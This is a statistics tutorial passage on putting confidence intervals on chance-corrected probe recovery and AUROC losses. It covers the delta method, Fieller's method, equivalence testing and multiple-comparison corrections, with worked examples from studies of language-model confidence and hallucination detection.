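Chance-corrected recovery is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so its uncertainty depends on both. Write $a$ and $b$ for the reduced and full probes' AUROCs minus 0.5, and $R = a/b$ for the recovery. If sampling errors $e_a$ and $e_b$ are small compared with $b$, then

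$$\frac{a+e_a}{b+e_b} \approx R + \frac{e_a - R\,e_b}{b}$$

and the standard error of the recovery is

$$\text{SE}_R \approx \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\text{SE}_a^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}_b^2 - 2R\,r\,\text{SE}_a\text{SE}_b}$$

This approximation is called the delta method. With AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.80, standard errors of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.012. Dividing by $b = 0.30$ gives 0.04, so recovery is 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% interval of 72% to 88%. Ignoring the correlation would more than double the standard error, to 8.5 points.

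If the AUROCs are 0.564 and 0.580 instead, recovery is still 80% and the square root is still 0.012. But $b$ is only 0.08, so the standard error is 15 points and the interval runs from 51% to 109%.

The same reasoning applies to performance gap recovered (PGR), except that the floor is usually another measured AUROC. Error in the floor affects both the numerator and the denominator, so a bootstrap has to recompute the floor, the ceiling and the probe's AUROC in every resample.

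### Fieller's method

The delta method fails when the full probe is close to chance, because errors in $b$ are then no longer small compared with $b$. Fieller (1954), in *Some Problems in Interval Estimation*, described a method that avoids dividing by an uncertain number. For each possible recovery $R$, it checks whether $a - Rb$ is compatible with zero. The interval contains every value of $R$ for which

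$$(a - Rb)^2 \le 1.96^2\left(\text{SE}_a^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}_b^2 - 2R\,r\,\text{SE}_a\text{SE}_b\right)$$

For the strong full probe, this gives 72% to 88%, the same as the delta method. For the weak one, it gives 46% to 114%, somewhat wider than before.

The interval has two finite ends only if $b$ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Otherwise the data are compatible with a full probe that does no better than chance, so the denominator may be zero and recovery could be any size. For example, if the full probe's AUROC is 0.53 and the reduced probe's is 0.524, with the same standard errors and correlation as before, recovery is again 80%, but Fieller's interval contains every real number.

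The interval can also split in two. If the reduced probe scores 0.56 and the full probe 0.53, the interval contains all recoveries above 111% and all those below −291%. The reduced probe clearly beats chance, but the full probe may be slightly above or below it, so recovery is either large and positive or large and negative.

Bootstrapping the ratio can hide the problem, because the resulting percentiles are almost always finite. Researchers should check how many resamples give the full probe an AUROC near or below 0.5 before trusting the interval.

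Kumaran uses the chance-corrected formula to measure how well stated confidence still predicts abstention after he removes what correctness and token probabilities explain. He doesn't calculate percentages when the original AUROC is at or below chance, and he marks one percentage as unreliable because the original AUROC is only slightly above chance. That percentage is for Kimi K2 on hard expert questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52, a recovery of 45%. The interval for the original AUROC, 0.48 to 0.61, includes the chance value of 0.5, so Fieller's interval for the recovery would be unbounded.

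The other percentages also need intervals. For Gemini 3 Flash on short factual questions, recovery was 36%, based on a remaining AUROC of 0.57 with an interval of 0.49 to 0.66. Even with the original AUROC held fixed, that interval corresponds to recoveries from below zero to more than 80%.

### Showing that little was lost

A nonsignificant difference between a reduced probe and a full probe doesn't show full recovery. If the reduced probe's AUROC is 0.01 lower, with a standard error of 0.04 on the difference, the 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.07 to 0.09. That interval includes zero, but it also includes large losses. Small test sets make nonsignificant results more likely, so treating nonsignificance as success would make it easier to claim full recovery with less data.

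Before running their tests, Mittal and Mittal predicted that the lexical baseline would fall within the interval of at least one of the more complex sampling methods for at least half the models. It did so for both models. But with only 12 correct answers from Llama, the semantic entropy interval alone ran from 0.499 to 0.859, which made the prediction easy to confirm.

To show that a loss in AUROC is small, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept. If this margin is 0.05, they can test at the 5% level whether the loss is smaller by checking whether the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is below 0.05. For example, if the full probe scores 0.80, the reduced probe scores 0.79 and the paired standard error is 0.013, the upper end is 0.031 and the reduced probe passes. Showing that two probes are equivalent, with neither better by more than the margin, requires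 the whole 90% interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

A loss can be statistically significant and still acceptable. If the reduced probe scores 0.772, the 95% interval for the loss is about 0.003 to 0.053, which is good evidence that the probe is worse. The upper end of the 90% interval is 0.049, which is good evidence that the loss is below 0.05.

A fixed AUROC margin means different things for different full probes. Losing 0.05 leaves a recovery of 83% if the full probe scores 0.80, but only 50% if it scores 0.60. Researchers who want to show a recovery of at least 80% can instead test whether

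$$(A_{\text{reduced}} - 0.5) - 0.8\,(A_{\text{full}} - 0.5)$$

is greater than zero. Like Fieller's method, this test doesn't divide by an uncertain number. With AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80, the expression equals 0.05 with a standard error of 0.012, which is clear evidence. With 0.575 and 0.580, it equals 0.011 with the same standard error, so the test can't confirm 80% recovery even though the estimated recovery is 94%.

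Kumaran also fixed a margin of 0.05 AUROC in advance, but he used it to show that a difference was large enough to matter. Across four models and two datasets, he tested whether the AUROC of stated confidence was more than 0.05 higher for predicting abstention than for predicting correctness. The gap exceeded 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations ($p = 0.008$). For confidence based on token probabilities, the gap exceeded 0.05 in only two ($p = 0.88$).

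The 0.88 doesn't show that the second gap is negligible. An equivalence test would require each interval to lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05, and none of the eight intervals for token probabilities does. For Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on short factual questions, the entire interval is above 0.05. Kumaran has better evidence that the gap is larger for stated confidence than for token probabilities, which was true in all eight combinations.

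### Many layers, models and datasets

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of producing at least one significant result when no real differences exist. When Mittal and Mittal tested their detectors on a second dataset, TruthfulQA, seven of the eight AUROC confidence intervals included 0.5. The eighth, for SelfCheckGPT on Llama, ran from 0.513 to 0.665. Eight independent tests with no signal would produce at least one interval that excludes 0.5 about a third of the time, so Mittal and Mittal attribute the result to multiple testing. Its $p$-value is about 0.02, which becomes 0.16 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests.

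The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives but is less strict after the smallest $p$-value. Either correction requires researchers to decide which tests to count. Kumaran applies neither, arguing that he tested only a few comparisons and specified them in advance. His main comparisons across models without extended reasoning include four significant results, with $p$-values of 0.004, 0.008, 0.016 and 0.039. If only those tests count, all four stay below 0.05 after a Holm correction. If the two nonsignificant tests of token probabilities also count, the two largest of these $p$-values rise to 0.06 and 0.12. Researchers should therefore fix the list of tests before they see the results.

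Intervals need a correction too if readers will compare many of them. For 28 layers, the Bonferroni method replaces 1.96 standard errors with 3.12 to give 95% confidence that every interval contains its layer's true AUROC. This makes the intervals wider than necessary because the AUROCs of neighbouring layers rise and fall together. A bootstrap can account for this correlation. In each resample, researchers measure how far every layer's AUROC moves from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maximums then replaces 1.96. It would range from about 1.96 if all the layers moved together perfectly to about 3.12 if they were independent.

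In exploratory work, such as screening thousands of neurons, researchers may accept some false positives. They can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. They sort the $p$-values from all $m$ tests from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and count that result and all those before it as significant. The 5% limit holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

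Adding datasets or models doesn't always add independent evidence. Kumaran's eight combinations come from only four models and two datasets, so a quirk of one model can affect two results and a quirk of one dataset can affect four. For comparisons that pool more combinations, he uses a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own baseline so that results from the same model don't count as independent. For token probabilities in the models without extended reasoning, the regression gave an average gap of 0.015, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.07. Testing more questions would narrow the uncertainty for each of the four models, but finding out whether the result holds for language models in general would require testing more models.
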